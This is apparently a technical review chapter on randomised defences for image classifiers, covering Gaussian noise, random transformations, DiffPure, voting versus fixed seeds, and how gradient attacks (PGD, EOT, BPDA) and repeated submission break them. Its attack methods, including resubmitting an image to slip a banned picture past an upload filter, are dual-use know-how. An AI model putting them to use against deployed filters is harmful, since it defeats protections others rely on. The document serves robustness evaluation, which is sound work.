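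Gao and colleagues limit their claim to defences that transform the input. This excludes dropout, although they expect similar results there, and their separate tests with gradient attacks included activation pruning. They lacked the computing power to test all of BaRT on ImageNet. Their theory assumes an attacker who knows the full range of random transformations, and they accept that randomness makes attacks harder for attackers with few queries and limited knowledge. They also exempt randomised smoothing used to certify predictions. In a companion article, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, they recommend using randomness differently, for example by splitting a task into independent parts so that an attack on one doesn't carry over to the others.

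They couldn't test DiffPure, a diffusion purification defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it over many steps. They expected it to follow the same pattern, because adding noise reduces invariance and removing it restores invariance. Later evidence partly supports this. DiffPure's developers reported 70.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) reports that two later evaluations found about 46%, and a third found 16.8% after controlling for randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* also attributes much of the defence's robustness to randomness.

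But 16.8% is well above the near-zero accuracy of an ordinary network, so some of the protection doesn't depend on randomness. Liu and Wei found that with fresh random values on each run, the cleaned-up copies of an image were more than three times as spread out as the small input changes they started from. When they held the random values fixed, the spread shrank from 1.00 to 0.24 in the l2 norm. The purifier therefore removes much of a perturbation's effect even when it is deterministic, which the one-dimensional example leaves out.

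### Choosing a strength

A designer who wants a certificate should choose σ for the radius that matters, as described for Gaussian noise. For other defences, the measurements above suggest a procedure:

1. Decide how much clean accuracy users can afford to lose, per draw or per vote, depending on what the system will return.
2. Retrain the network separately at each strength under consideration, and discard the strengths that lose too much accuracy.
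3. For the rest, measure D at the test images and the slope s along a fixed set of lines.
4. Attack each one, and report the share of all test images that stay correct next to the same figure for the undefended network.

The last step prevents the mistake in the one-dimensional example, where a defence looked better because it had already failed on the difficult points.

Sitawarin and colleagues automated a search of this kind for random transformations on ImageNette, using Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings to try. For each candidate, the program trained a network on a fifth of the data and measured its accuracy under a shortened attack on 200 images. One search ran up to 160 trials and took about two days on two graphics cards. The final defence applied 14 transformations in a row, drawn from 18 types.

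This defence had 89% accuracy on clean images and 71% under the standard attack on randomised defences, but only 6% under the team's own full-strength attack. Careful tuning had found the scheme's best setting, but no setting worked well. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, using more transformations generally raised accuracy under attack and lowered it on clean images.

The team also tried each group of transformations alone. With blurring, edge detection or style changes, clean accuracy stayed above 97%, but accuracy under attack was 0%. Adding noise gave the highest accuracy under attack, 8%, but the lowest clean accuracy, 81%. The team expected the 8% to fall towards zero if the attack ran for more steps.

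## Choosing one draw, a vote or a fixed seed

The designer must also decide how the system turns random draws into an answer. It can return the label from one fresh draw or take a vote over several. It can also start every query from the same seed, the number from which a computer generates its random values. The defence then adds the same noise or drops the same units every time, which makes the classifier deterministic.

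### How much a vote reduces the error

A vote over n draws takes n runs of the network. With two labels and an error rate of e per draw, a vote of three is wrong if at least two draws are wrong, which has probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³.

For e = 15.9%, this is 6.8%. The table extends the calculation to larger votes, for images at several distances from a flat border under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25. (A coin toss settles ties in the votes of 100.)

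| Distance inside the true class | One draw wrong | Vote of 3 wrong | Vote of 25 wrong | Vote of 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.15% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 0.25 | 15.9% | 6.8% | 0.003% | Almost never |
| 0.1 | 34.5% | 27.4% | 5.4% | 0.07% |
| 0.01 | 48.4% | 47.6% | 43.6% | 37.5% |

Using 25 draws makes the label nearly deterministic for images away from the border, but even 100 draws leave it almost as random as before for images very close to the border.

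Voting also helps an attacker whose image has crossed the border. For an image 0.25 past it, the chance of getting the true label falls from 15.9% with a single draw to 0.003% with a vote of 25 draws.

A system can save computing time by stopping the vote as soon as the result is certain. In a vote of 25 draws, that happens once one label has 13 votes, which takes about 15 draws on average if 84% of draws agree. The answer is the same as with all 25 draws, but an attacker who can time the responses learns roughly how close an image is to the border between labels.

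### Submitting the same image again

An attacker who needs only one wrong label can keep submitting the same image until the classifier gives one. Lucas and colleagues call this weakness the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. The attacker doesn't need gradients or scores, as long as queries are cheap and failed ones carry no penalty. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter might be in this position.

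If each query returns the true label with probability p, then N independent queries all return it with probability p^N. For p = 0.99, this probability is 90% for 10 queries, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. A classifier that labels an image correctly 99% of the time will therefore probably mislabel it at least once in 100 queries.

On CIFAR-10, Lucas and colleagues compared randomized smoothing that drew fresh noise for every query with a version that reused the same noise. With fresh noise, the share of images that never received a wrong label fell as the number of tries rose, even when each label was decided by a vote over 100 draws. The share stayed level when the noise was reused, because repeated queries returned the same label. These were ordinary test images, so the attacker didn't need to perturb them.

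Voting makes resubmission much less effective. For the image 0.25 inside the border, the chance that ten submissions all get the correct label is 18% with single draws, 50% with votes of three and 99.97% with votes of 25. With votes of 100, an image 0.12 inside the border gets a wrong label less than once in 10,000 votes, so 100 submissions have less than a 1% chance of producing one. Resubmission is therefore a threat for almost any image when the classifier uses single draws, but only for images very close to the border when it uses a large vote.

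### Fixing the random values

A fixed seed stops resubmission without the extra computation of a vote, but it might make the defence easier to attack with gradients, because an attacker who knows the seed knows which noise the classifier will add. Lucas and colleagues tested this by using PGD to attack three defences, each with fresh noise and with fixed noise.

For randomized smoothing, the two versions reached the same accuracy under attack at about five draws. Lucas and colleagues conclude that its robustness in this test came from combining predictions for several nearby inputs, not from the unpredictability of the noise. The second defence adds noise to an image, then repeatedly adjusts the image to make it more typical of the training data, as scored by an energy-based model. For this defence, fresh and fixed noise gave nearly identical results at all four perturbation sizes tested.

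DiffPure was the exception, with an accuracy under attack of 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed seed. Alternating between two seeds gave 83%, and using three matched the accuracy with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues infer that most of the robustness comes from the denoising, which works without fresh randomness.

The other 21 points may not be real protection either. An attacker who knows that the system alternates between two seeds can compute the gradient for each and average them, so two seeds shouldn't be much harder to attack than one. Later evaluations also found much lower accuracy for ordinary DiffPure, which suggests that the attack behind the 88% was weak.

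Fixing the seed also makes a defence easier to test. Lucas and colleagues propose a brute-force check that lays a grid along one to six directions in the space of images and classifies every grid point within the allowed perturbation size. If this check finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses in the same directions, the gradients are misleading.

They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that other researchers had already broken. The grid found 95% of the images known to be vulnerable, while a single run of PGD found 63%. On an undefended network, the grid found 98% and the single run found 92%. They recommend that anyone who publishes a randomised defence also test a deterministic version.

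### What an attacker gains from stable answers

Lucas and colleagues argue that a deterministic version is guaranteed to do at least as well as the random one does over N tries. This is true on average over seeds, but not for every image. Suppose each of 10,000 images has a 99% chance of getting its true label on a fresh draw. With a fixed seed, about 100 of them always get a wrong label and the rest never do. With fresh draws, about 6,300 get at least one wrong label in 100 tries, but none is wrong every time.

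The 100 permanent errors are useful to an attacker because an image that fools the system once will fool it on every later submission, and the attacker can share that image with others. Stable labels also help ordinary decision-based attacks, which rely on the same image always getting the same label.

With one fixed draw of Gaussian noise, the defence adds the same constant to every image. If the border is flat and 0.25 from the image, and σ = 0.25, this moves the border towards or away from the image by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.25. The image is already on the wrong side with 16% of seeds, and the border is more than 0.5 away with another 16%. A vote over 100 fixed draws reduces the standard deviation to about 0.03, so in this simple case the defence is close to the majority classifier.

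The certificate for randomized smoothing relies on noise that is independent of the image, so it no longer holds if the attacker knows the seed and can choose an image to suit the noise. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) shows that a vote over enough draws fixed in advance can still preserve a randomised classifier's robustness. The number of draws needed grows with the logarithm of the number of altered images the attacker can choose from.

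A standard tail bound shows roughly how many that is. Suppose the true label has a probability of at least p, above one half, at each of M altered images. A single vote over n draws is wrong with probability at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²), so the chance that the fixed vote is wrong at any of the M images is at most M times that. To keep this chance below β, it is enough to use

n = ln(M/β) / (2(p − ½)²).

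If the attacker can change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 levels either way, M is 17^3072. With p = 0.9 and β = 0.001, n is about 27,000. A vote over 100 fixed draws may resist known attacks, as it did for Lucas and colleagues, but 100 draws are too few for this guarantee to apply.

Ahmadi and colleagues removed the randomness from a defence called Random Projection Filters by fixing its draws, and its accuracy under attack improved. Their method also adds a vote, which may explain the improvement.

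If the system computes its seed from the image, changing one pixel by one brightness level produces a new seed and so a new random draw. An attacker can then submit 100 altered copies that look identical and get 100 independent tries, just as if the system drew new noise for each query. Using a single secret seed for all images avoids this.

The same choice arises in defences against model copying, in which an attacker trains a new network on the probabilities that a service returns. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, chose a deterministic defence because an attacker can average out fresh randomness by repeating a query. One optional setting deliberately returns wrong labels for some inputs. They accept that these inputs will always get wrong labels, and consider this arguably better than inconsistent answers.

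If a system can run the classifier around 100 times per query, its designer should normally use a vote with fresh draws, which keeps the certificate and means an attacker gains little by resubmitting an image. If it can run the classifier only once per query, a fixed seed makes resubmission useless, but it also makes the classifier deterministic, so it needs to be tested as a deterministic network.

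### When a random choice beats each of its members

The theoretical case for a single draw is stronger when the attacker gets only one attempt, because the attacker must commit to a perturbation before the defence makes its draw. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) calls such an attacker an oblivious adversary, who knows the algorithm completely but does not control its randomness.

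The relevant measure is adversarial risk, which Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) define in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* as a randomised classifier's average error rate when the attacker uses the worst perturbation for each image.

Suppose one perturbation of an image fools network A and another fools network B, but none fools both. An attacker who knows which network is running always succeeds. If the system instead tosses a coin to choose the network after the attacker has chosen a perturbation, no perturbation succeeds more than half the time. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, call this a matching penny configuration, after the game in which a player's safest strategy is to show heads or tails at random.

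They prove that for any such mixture of classifiers,

risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average matching penny gap.

For each image, the gap is the total probability of the members that the attacker can fool one at a time, minus the largest total probability of members that a single perturbation can fool at once. In the example above, the gap is 1 − ½ = ½.

A positive gap doesn't guarantee that the mixture beats its best member. Suppose networks A and B have adversarial risks of 30% and 50%, so their average is 40%. If 10% of images are in a matching penny configuration, an equal mixture has a risk of 35%, which is worse than A's, so the designer should use A alone. If 30% are, the mixture's risk falls to 25%, which is better than A's.

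Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also show that classifiers with parallel borders have no gap, because a perturbation that reaches the farther border also crosses the nearer one. Gaussian noise at a flat border is an example, since each draw only moves the border towards or away from the image. Choosing randomly between these shifted classifiers is no more robust than using the best of them.

The advantage also depends on limiting the attacker to one attempt. If each attempt succeeds half the time, an attacker has a 75% chance of at least one success in two attempts and a 97% chance in five. A system that relies on a mixture therefore has to block repeated submissions, including slightly altered copies.

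### An early argument for mixtures

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat attack and defence as a game in which the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. The attacker incurs a small penalty, either for each image altered or for the size of the change. They prove that no pair of deterministic strategies is stable, because if the defender trains against the best attack, a different attack becomes the best one.

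Their second theorem pairs any deterministic classifier with a second one that is optimal against the best attack on the first. A mixture that usually uses the first classifier and occasionally the second has a strictly lower penalised risk than the first alone. In their illustration, 8 attacks succeed against the original classifier and 7 after adversarial training. With an equal mixture, 2 of the original 8 always succeed, while the other 6 and 3 new ones each succeed half the time, for an average of 6.5 successful attacks.

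The theorem applies to two classes and an attacker who does not randomise. It also depends on the penalty, because without it the game can have a stable pair of deterministic strategies. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues later allowed both sides to randomise and proved that approximately stable pairs of strategies then always exist (*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, 2021).

Pinot and colleagues also built a mixture for CIFAR-10. It used an adversarially trained network on 80% of queries and, on the other 20%, a second network trained on attacks against the first. Under PGD, the mixture's accuracy was 55%, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Under Carlini–Wagner with an l2 limit of 0.8, it was 53%, compared with 35%.

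The mixture's 53% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack looks too high. If the first network is as robust as the adversarially trained one in the comparison, an attack on it alone would reduce its accuracy to 35%. The mixture uses that network 80% of the time, so even if the second network were always right, the mixture's accuracy would be at most 0.8 × 35% + 20% = 48%. A stronger attack was therefore probably available. When two networks have gradients in opposing directions, an attack that follows their average can stall, even though attacking one of them would work.

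Later research confirmed the problem. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) reports that existing methods for building such mixtures had proved more vulnerable than first claimed. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, calls for better ways of training them.

### Whether a deterministic classifier can do as well

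Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that with two classes, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as a given randomised one. Let h(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier returns class 1 rather than class 0. Each threshold t between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic classifier that returns 1 whenever h(x) is above t. If t is drawn uniformly at random, the resulting classifier returns 1 with probability h(x), just as the original does.

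With two classes, the perturbation that lowers the true label's probability the most is also the best one against every threshold, so the attacker does just as well choosing it before t is drawn. For some irregular functions h this is only approximately true, but the conclusion still holds. The randomised classifier's risk is therefore at least the average of the threshold classifiers' risks, and the best threshold classifier's risk is no higher than that average.

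The paper gives a small example with four data points, one with weight ½ and three with weight ⅙. The best straight-line classifier has a risk of ⅓, and an equal mixture of two such classifiers has a risk of ¼. Thresholding the mixture's probability of returning 1 gives two deterministic rules, one that returns 1 if either classifier does and one that returns 1 only if both do. Their risks average ¼, and each risk is a multiple of ⅙, so the better rule has a risk of at most ⅙. That is lower than the mixture's risk, but the rule's decision boundary is no longer a straight line.

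For Gaussian noise on the image, the threshold rule is a smoothed vote that returns label 1 when the share of noisy copies given that label exceeds t. The best t may not be one half, so the theorem doesn't prove that a simple majority vote is at least as robust as single draws. The designer would have to find a good threshold by testing.

The deterministic rule usually takes more computation. A vote among ten networks runs all ten for each query, while a mixture runs only one, drawn at random. Dbouk and Shanbhag show that a mixture's adversarial risk is never higher than that of its worst member, whereas a deterministic classifier that averages the members' scores can have a higher risk than any of them.

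The theorem fails with more than two classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five equally likely images, each from a different class, arranged in a ring. An attacker can turn any two neighbours into the same altered image. A deterministic classifier must give that image a single label, so it can protect only one of the two neighbours. It can fully protect at most two of the five images, so its risk is at least ⅗. A randomised classifier can give each neighbour's label half the time, which reduces the risk to ½.

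The advantage can be larger with K images from K classes, where every two images share an altered image but no three do. A deterministic classifier can protect only one of them, so its risk is 1 − 1/K, while a randomised one can achieve ½ or less. With ten classes, the risks are 90% and at most 50%. This arrangement is possible in the l2 norm but not in the l-infinity norm, where a single altered image is common to the whole group whenever every two images in it share one.

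These are constructed examples, and real photographs may rarely resemble them. Two images can share an altered copy only if the distance between them is at most twice the perturbation limit, which is 1.0 for an l2 limit of 0.5. Two unrelated CIFAR-10 images are typically 17 or more apart. If no images of different classes are close enough to share an altered copy, some deterministic classifier can in principle label every altered copy correctly, and randomising gives no further protection.

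## Testing against an attacker who has gradients

A white-box attacker knows everything about a randomised defence except the random values it will draw next. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept keeping these values secret because the defence draws new ones for every query. They don't accept secrecy about the method itself, and they see very little value in tests against attackers who are unaware of the defence. By that standard, most of the original tests of random cropping, resizing and compression have little value.

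### How PGD works and why random draws make it noisy

Most white-box tests use projected gradient descent (PGD). Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the true label y less probability. Each step changes the current image x to

x + η × sign(∇L),

where the gradient ∇L has one number for each colour value, sign turns each number into +1 or −1, and η is the step size. If a colour value ends up more than ε from its original, the attack moves it back to that limit. With ε = 8/255 and η = 1/255, every colour value moves by one brightness level per step and can reach its limit in eight steps.

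Under a randomised defence, the gradient depends on the draw θ. Suppose that for one colour value the gradient averages 0.1 over all draws, with a standard deviation of 1. The gradient from a single draw then has the right sign only 54% of the time. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradients from m draws before taking each step:

(1/m) × (∇L(θ₁) + … + ∇L(θ_m)).

With m = 100, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 and the sign is right 84% of the time.

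An attack with k steps and m draws per step computes k × m gradients, so a fair comparison between attacks keeps this product fixed. Plain PGD with a fresh draw at each step also averages out noise, but across steps instead of within each one. In the example, 100 single-draw steps move the colour value the right way about 54 times and the wrong way about 46 times. The net movement averages 8 steps with a standard deviation of 10, so the value ends up on the right side 79% of the time, nearly as often as with one averaged step. This only works if the steps are small enough that the colour value doesn't keep hitting its limit. Gao and colleagues found that attacks without averaging did better with small steps, while attacks with averaging needed larger ones.

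A huge number of possible random draws doesn't necessarily help the defence. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attacker can often make an image that is adversarial on a moderate number of draws, and that image then fools the classifier on new draws too.

### Steps that have no useful gradient

JPEG compression rounds numbers, and a slight change to a number usually doesn't change its rounded value. The gradient through the rounding is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD can't use it to choose a direction.

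Athalye, Carlini and Wagner solved this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* with backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real transformation to compute the network's output, but uses a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. The simplest substitute is the identity, which treats the transformation as if it returned its input unchanged. The identity works well for rounding because its slope of 1 matches the average effect of a small change in the input, even though the true slope of rounding is 0 at almost every point.

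An attacker can also write a smooth version of the transformation or train a small network to imitate it. The identity is a good substitute for the transformation only if the transformed image resembles the original. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared several defences on clean images and found that blurring and JPEG compression stay close to the identity, while defences that rebuild the image with a diffusion model do not.

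### The 2018 defences, with and without averaging

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT and BPDA to break several new defences. Against random resizing and padding, they ran PGD for 1,000 steps with 30 random draws per step, changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. Accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs fell to 0%. Accuracy with random cropping also fell to 0%, under an l2 limit of about 26 for a 299 × 299 image. Tramèr and colleagues broke a later group of defences in 2020 with similar methods.

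These results suggested that an attacker needs EOT to break a randomised defence. Gao and colleagues tested this by repeating five of the attacks with the original code but only one gradient per step, adjusting the number of steps and the step size:

| Defence | Original attack: steps × gradients per step | Success | Repeat: steps, one gradient each | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping (Guo and colleagues) | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
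| Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (Dhillon and colleagues) | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| A detector that adds Gaussian noise | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Attacking random resizing took only 200 gradients per image instead of 30,000. For cropping, the attack used one random crop per step, although the defence takes a vote over 30 crops. The main adjustment was to reduce the step size to one hundredth of the original.

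Only the first three rows describe randomised classifiers. k-Winners-Take-All is deterministic, and the original attack on it averaged gradients over random points near the image because the network's own gradients were erratic. The last defence uses noise to flag images that look suspiciously stable, and doesn't randomise the label. Dhillon and Carlini later found that the 2018 attack on activation pruning had used a faulty copy of the defence, weaker than the real one, and they needed a new attack to break the correct version. Gao and colleagues started from the 2018 code, so their result for activation pruning may describe the faulty copy.

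Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in a new test, where they rotated each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way and gave the attacker 50 gradients. The attack succeeded on 100% of images whether it took ten steps with five draws each or 50 steps with one draw each. When the attacker had to produce a particular label, both versions succeeded on 99%.

Averaging gradients over several noise draws helped against strong Gaussian noise. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, a targeted attack using 1,000 gradients succeeded on 40.3% of images when it took 100 steps with 10 draws per step, compared with 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one draw each. With σ = 0.25, plain PGD did well if it ran for long enough.

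Gao and colleagues still recommend EOT for a strong test, but they warn that starting with it can make a weak defence look as if only a sophisticated attacker could break it. An evaluator who tunes plain PGD first can see whether that simpler attack is enough.

### How BaRT's own test went wrong

BaRT, which chains up to ten random transformations, survived longer because its developers' attack had poor gradients. The attack relied on small imitation networks for most transformations, including many whose exact gradients were available. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence on ImageNette, since the original code and weights weren't public, and attacked it with PGD and EOT for 40 steps at a limit of 16 levels. Only the source of the gradients changed:

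| Gradients used by the attack | Accuracy, nearly all transformations | Accuracy, only those with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation networks for most transformations | 52% | 65% |
| Identity for every transformation | 36% | 41% |
| Exact where available, imitation elsewhere | 25% | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26% |

Accuracy on clean images was about 88% in both cases. The imitation networks did worse than the identity, which needs no training. One reason is that each output pixel depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the networks couldn't imitate a crop that moves pixels much further. They had also trained on ordinary images, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had already altered. Because the attack multiplies the gradients of successive transformations, one bad substitute can spoil the final gradient.

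Exact gradients were not enough either. For their own defence, which they had tuned to be as robust as possible, Sitawarin and colleagues used only transformations with exact gradients. They compared standard EOT with AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, and with a new attack of their own:

| Attack | ImageNette, limit 16/255 | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
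| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| PGD with standard EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| New attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

AutoAttack did badly because it normally stops working on an image after the first wrong label. This saves computation when the network is deterministic, but a randomised network may have given the wrong label by chance on that one run.

The new attack made three changes, all of which reduce the effect of noise in the gradients:

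- It averages the network's scores over the draws and then maximises the lead of the best wrong class over the true one. Standard EOT computes a separate loss for each draw, and draws on which the network is confidently right contribute almost nothing to the gradient.
- It gives less weight to gradients that pass through the network's main blocks than to those that bypass them, because the latter agree better between draws.
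- It uses momentum, which carries part of each step over into later ones and so averages gradients across steps. It combines several momentum terms that fade at different rates.

Accuracy fell only to 23% with the momentum but without the new loss, and only to 51% with the first two changes but no momentum. The attack also needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off.

The new attack gained only 4 percentage points over the standard attack on CIFAR-10, but 64 on ImageNette. The standard attack was therefore nearly adequate on CIFAR-10 and badly misleading on ImageNette, and an evaluator couldn't have told the two cases apart from its results alone. An evaluator can't assume that an attack that works well on small images will also work well on large ones.

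The 30% that remained on CIFAR-10 is real protection compared with an ordinary network, which scored 0%. But adversarial training, which trains a deterministic network on attacked images, gave 45–47% on CIFAR-10 and 33–37% on ImageNette. Combining it with the random transformations gave 41% on CIFAR-10 and 9% on ImageNette, both lower than adversarial training alone.

### Diffusion purification

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the most heavily tested randomised defence of recent years, DiffPure. It purifies each image in two stages before an ordinary classifier labels it:

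1. Add Gaussian noise to the image, using the noise schedule of a pretrained diffusion model.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards in many small steps. Each step removes some noise and adds a little fresh noise.

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses the first 100 of the model's 1,000 noise levels. With the usual schedule, this is equivalent to noise of about σ = 0.17 on the 0-to-1 scale. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise always brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. However, too much noise destroys the content of the image, and they didn't prove that the two distributions are close at the noise level DiffPure uses. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) attribute some of the defence's failures to the remaining difference.

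Computing the gradient by ordinary back-propagation takes too much memory because it stores the results of every denoising step. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second differential equation and needs the same amount of memory for any number of steps. They reported about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at a limit of 8 levels, better than adversarial training at the time.

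Gao and colleagues could not test DiffPure because attacking eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their hardware, but they had doubts about the original test. It used 100 steps and 20 to 30 draws, fewer than attacks on some much simpler defences had needed. It also did not include a search for adversarial images that the diffusion model would leave intact.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that the adjoint method gives a good gradient only if the numerical solver is accurate. They instead computed gradients through a shorter purification, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps so that ordinary back-propagation fits in memory. Under PGD with EOT, accuracy was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with gradients from the shorter purification. Accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack with the new gradients, and 81.5%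 under BPDA.

Later attacks computed gradients through the full purification. *DiffAttack* (2023) saved memory by processing one segment at a time, and Li and colleagues recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them. Their attack reduced accuracy to 45.8% with 200 steps and 20 draws per step. Doubling the draws gave 45.6% and doubling the steps gave 46.2%, so the attack seemed to have reached its limit.

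Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found errors in earlier code for these gradients. In some versions, rounding caused the attack to use slightly different time steps when computing the gradient than when purifying the image. They also objected to scoring each attacked image on a single purification, which says little about how often it would fool the defence. The results on CIFAR-10 up to this point are:

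| Test | Gradients | An image counts as correct if | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint method | One draw is right | 71% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Shorter purification | One draw is right | 47% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Full | One draw is right | 46% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 10 steps | Full, corrected | One draw is right | 48% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 100 steps | Full, corrected | All ten draws are right | 17% |
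| Kassis and colleagues, 100 steps | Full, corrected | Most of ten draws are right | 39% |

All these attacks had an l-infinity limit of 8 levels, though the classifiers and test images varied. The drop from 48% to 17% is partly due to the stricter rule, which counts one wrong label in ten draws as a failure. The 17% applies when an attacker can submit an image ten times to a single-draw classifier, and the 39% applies when the classifier takes a vote over its draws. DiffPure with a vote therefore keeps some protection against this kind of perturbation, but its accuracy is lower than the 45–47% that adversarial training gave in the CIFAR-10 tests of Sitawarin and colleagues.

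In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging over all draws, as EOT does, weakens the attack because the useful gradients come only from the draws that an attacker can exploit. Their attack concentrates on those draws. When Kassis and colleagues reran it with corrected gradients, the vote's accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 39.5% under the standard attack. The difference is three images out of 256, so most of the attack's earlier advantage probably came from errors in the code it was compared with.

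MimicDiffusion, a related defence, generates a new image from pure noise and uses the original image only to guide the process. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs gradients of gradients, which software libraries don't compute by default. The original test was run without these, and the reported accuracy under attack was about 92%. Kassis and colleagues included them and measured 26–28% for a vote over 128 draws, and 3–4% when every draw had to be right.

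Kassis and colleagues also attacked DiffPure with smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels, which are harder for the added noise to hide. Even when the defence used a vote, accuracy fell to 0% on ImageNet and about 3% on CIFAR-10. This attack limits how different the image looks, as measured by a trained model of visual similarity, rather than how much each colour value changes. Carlini and colleagues would not say this breaks a defence that promises only l-infinity robustness, because a fair attack has to respect the stated limits. But Nie and colleagues had promoted DiffPure as protection against unseen types of attack, so the result counts against that claim.

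Existing diffusion purifiers also lost much of their accuracy under strong attacks in tests from 2025 and 2026. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked one that scored 70.7% on clean images. Gradients from a trained imitation network were useless and left accuracy at 69%. A second attack, which took two days on two data-centre graphics cards, reduced it to 28.1% on average and 14.1% by a worst-case count. *TARO* (2026) repeated the smooth attack on CIFAR-10 and measured 0.0% for both a version of DiffPure and one-step denoising. The certificates for one-step denoising still hold, since they cover only small l2 perturbations. *TARO*'s own purifier did much better, but it is new, and DiffPure also looked strong in its first year.

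The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) accepts that defences that purify images with a diffusion model are broken by attacks that take gradients through the full purification process. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) shows how new defences of this type are currently tested, using PGD with 200 steps, 20 random draws per step and exact gradients. That is a reasonable minimum, but Sitawarin and colleagues needed five times as many steps against a defence without a diffusion model.

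### Switching the randomness off, then on again

When an attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attack may be faulty, and accuracy under attack looks the same in both cases. Carlini and colleagues recommend separating the two by removing the randomness first. Adapted to the defences covered here, the procedure is:

1. Attack the base classifier without the defence. PGD should succeed on almost every image unless the network has had adversarial training.
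2. Add the defence with one fixed draw, such as a single noise pattern or one set of dropped units, and attack again. The attacker knows the draw, so no averaging is necessary.
3. If this attack fails, repair it before going on. Replace gradient substitutes with exact gradients where possible, try other step sizes, and check that the attack uses the same random values when it computes the output and the gradient.
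4. Restore the randomness gradually, for example by choosing among two fixed draws, then ten, then drawing afresh each time. At each stage, tune the step size and the number of draws again.
5. Double the number of steps, then the number of draws, until neither lowers accuracy.
6. Score the final images on fresh draws that the attack didn't use, following the rule that the real system will follow: one draw, repeated submissions or a vote.

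*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) applied the idea behind the second step to diffusion purifiers by giving the attacker the purifier's exact random values. It concluded that the purifiers had mostly relied on hiding the effective attack directions and could do little to remove a perturbation designed for known random values.

Several results should make an evaluator suspicious:

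| Warning sign | What it means |
|---|---|
| The attack fails against one fixed draw | The attack is probably faulty, because there is no randomness left to explain the failure |
| Success stays the same as the randomness returns | The randomness isn't hindering this attacker |
| More steps or more draws still lower accuracy | The attack hasn't finished, so the measured accuracy is too high |
| A one-step attack beats PGD | PGD has a bug or a bad step size |
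| A larger perturbation limit doesn't lower accuracy | The attack is flawed, since every smaller perturbation is still allowed |
| Accuracy stays above guessing at an l-infinity limit of 0.5 | The attack is broken, because this limit lets it turn any image plain grey |
| Random noise, or an attack computed on the base classifier, fools images that PGD on the full defence doesn't | The gradients through the defence are misleading |

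In the original tests of activation pruning, attacks that ignored the pruning did more damage than attacks computed through it, which is the last of these signs. For the comparison with random noise, Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 noise samples per image. They also recommend comparing attacks image by image and counting an image as safe only if every attack fails on it, because two attacks with the same average success rate can succeed on different images.

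A defence can pass all these checks and still be weak. Li and colleagues doubled both the steps and the draws against DiffPure without lowering its accuracy, but this couldn't show how it would perform against a different kind of perturbation. Carlini and colleagues describe their own list as neither necessary nor sufficient, and ask evaluators to think about why a particular defence might make a particular attack fail.

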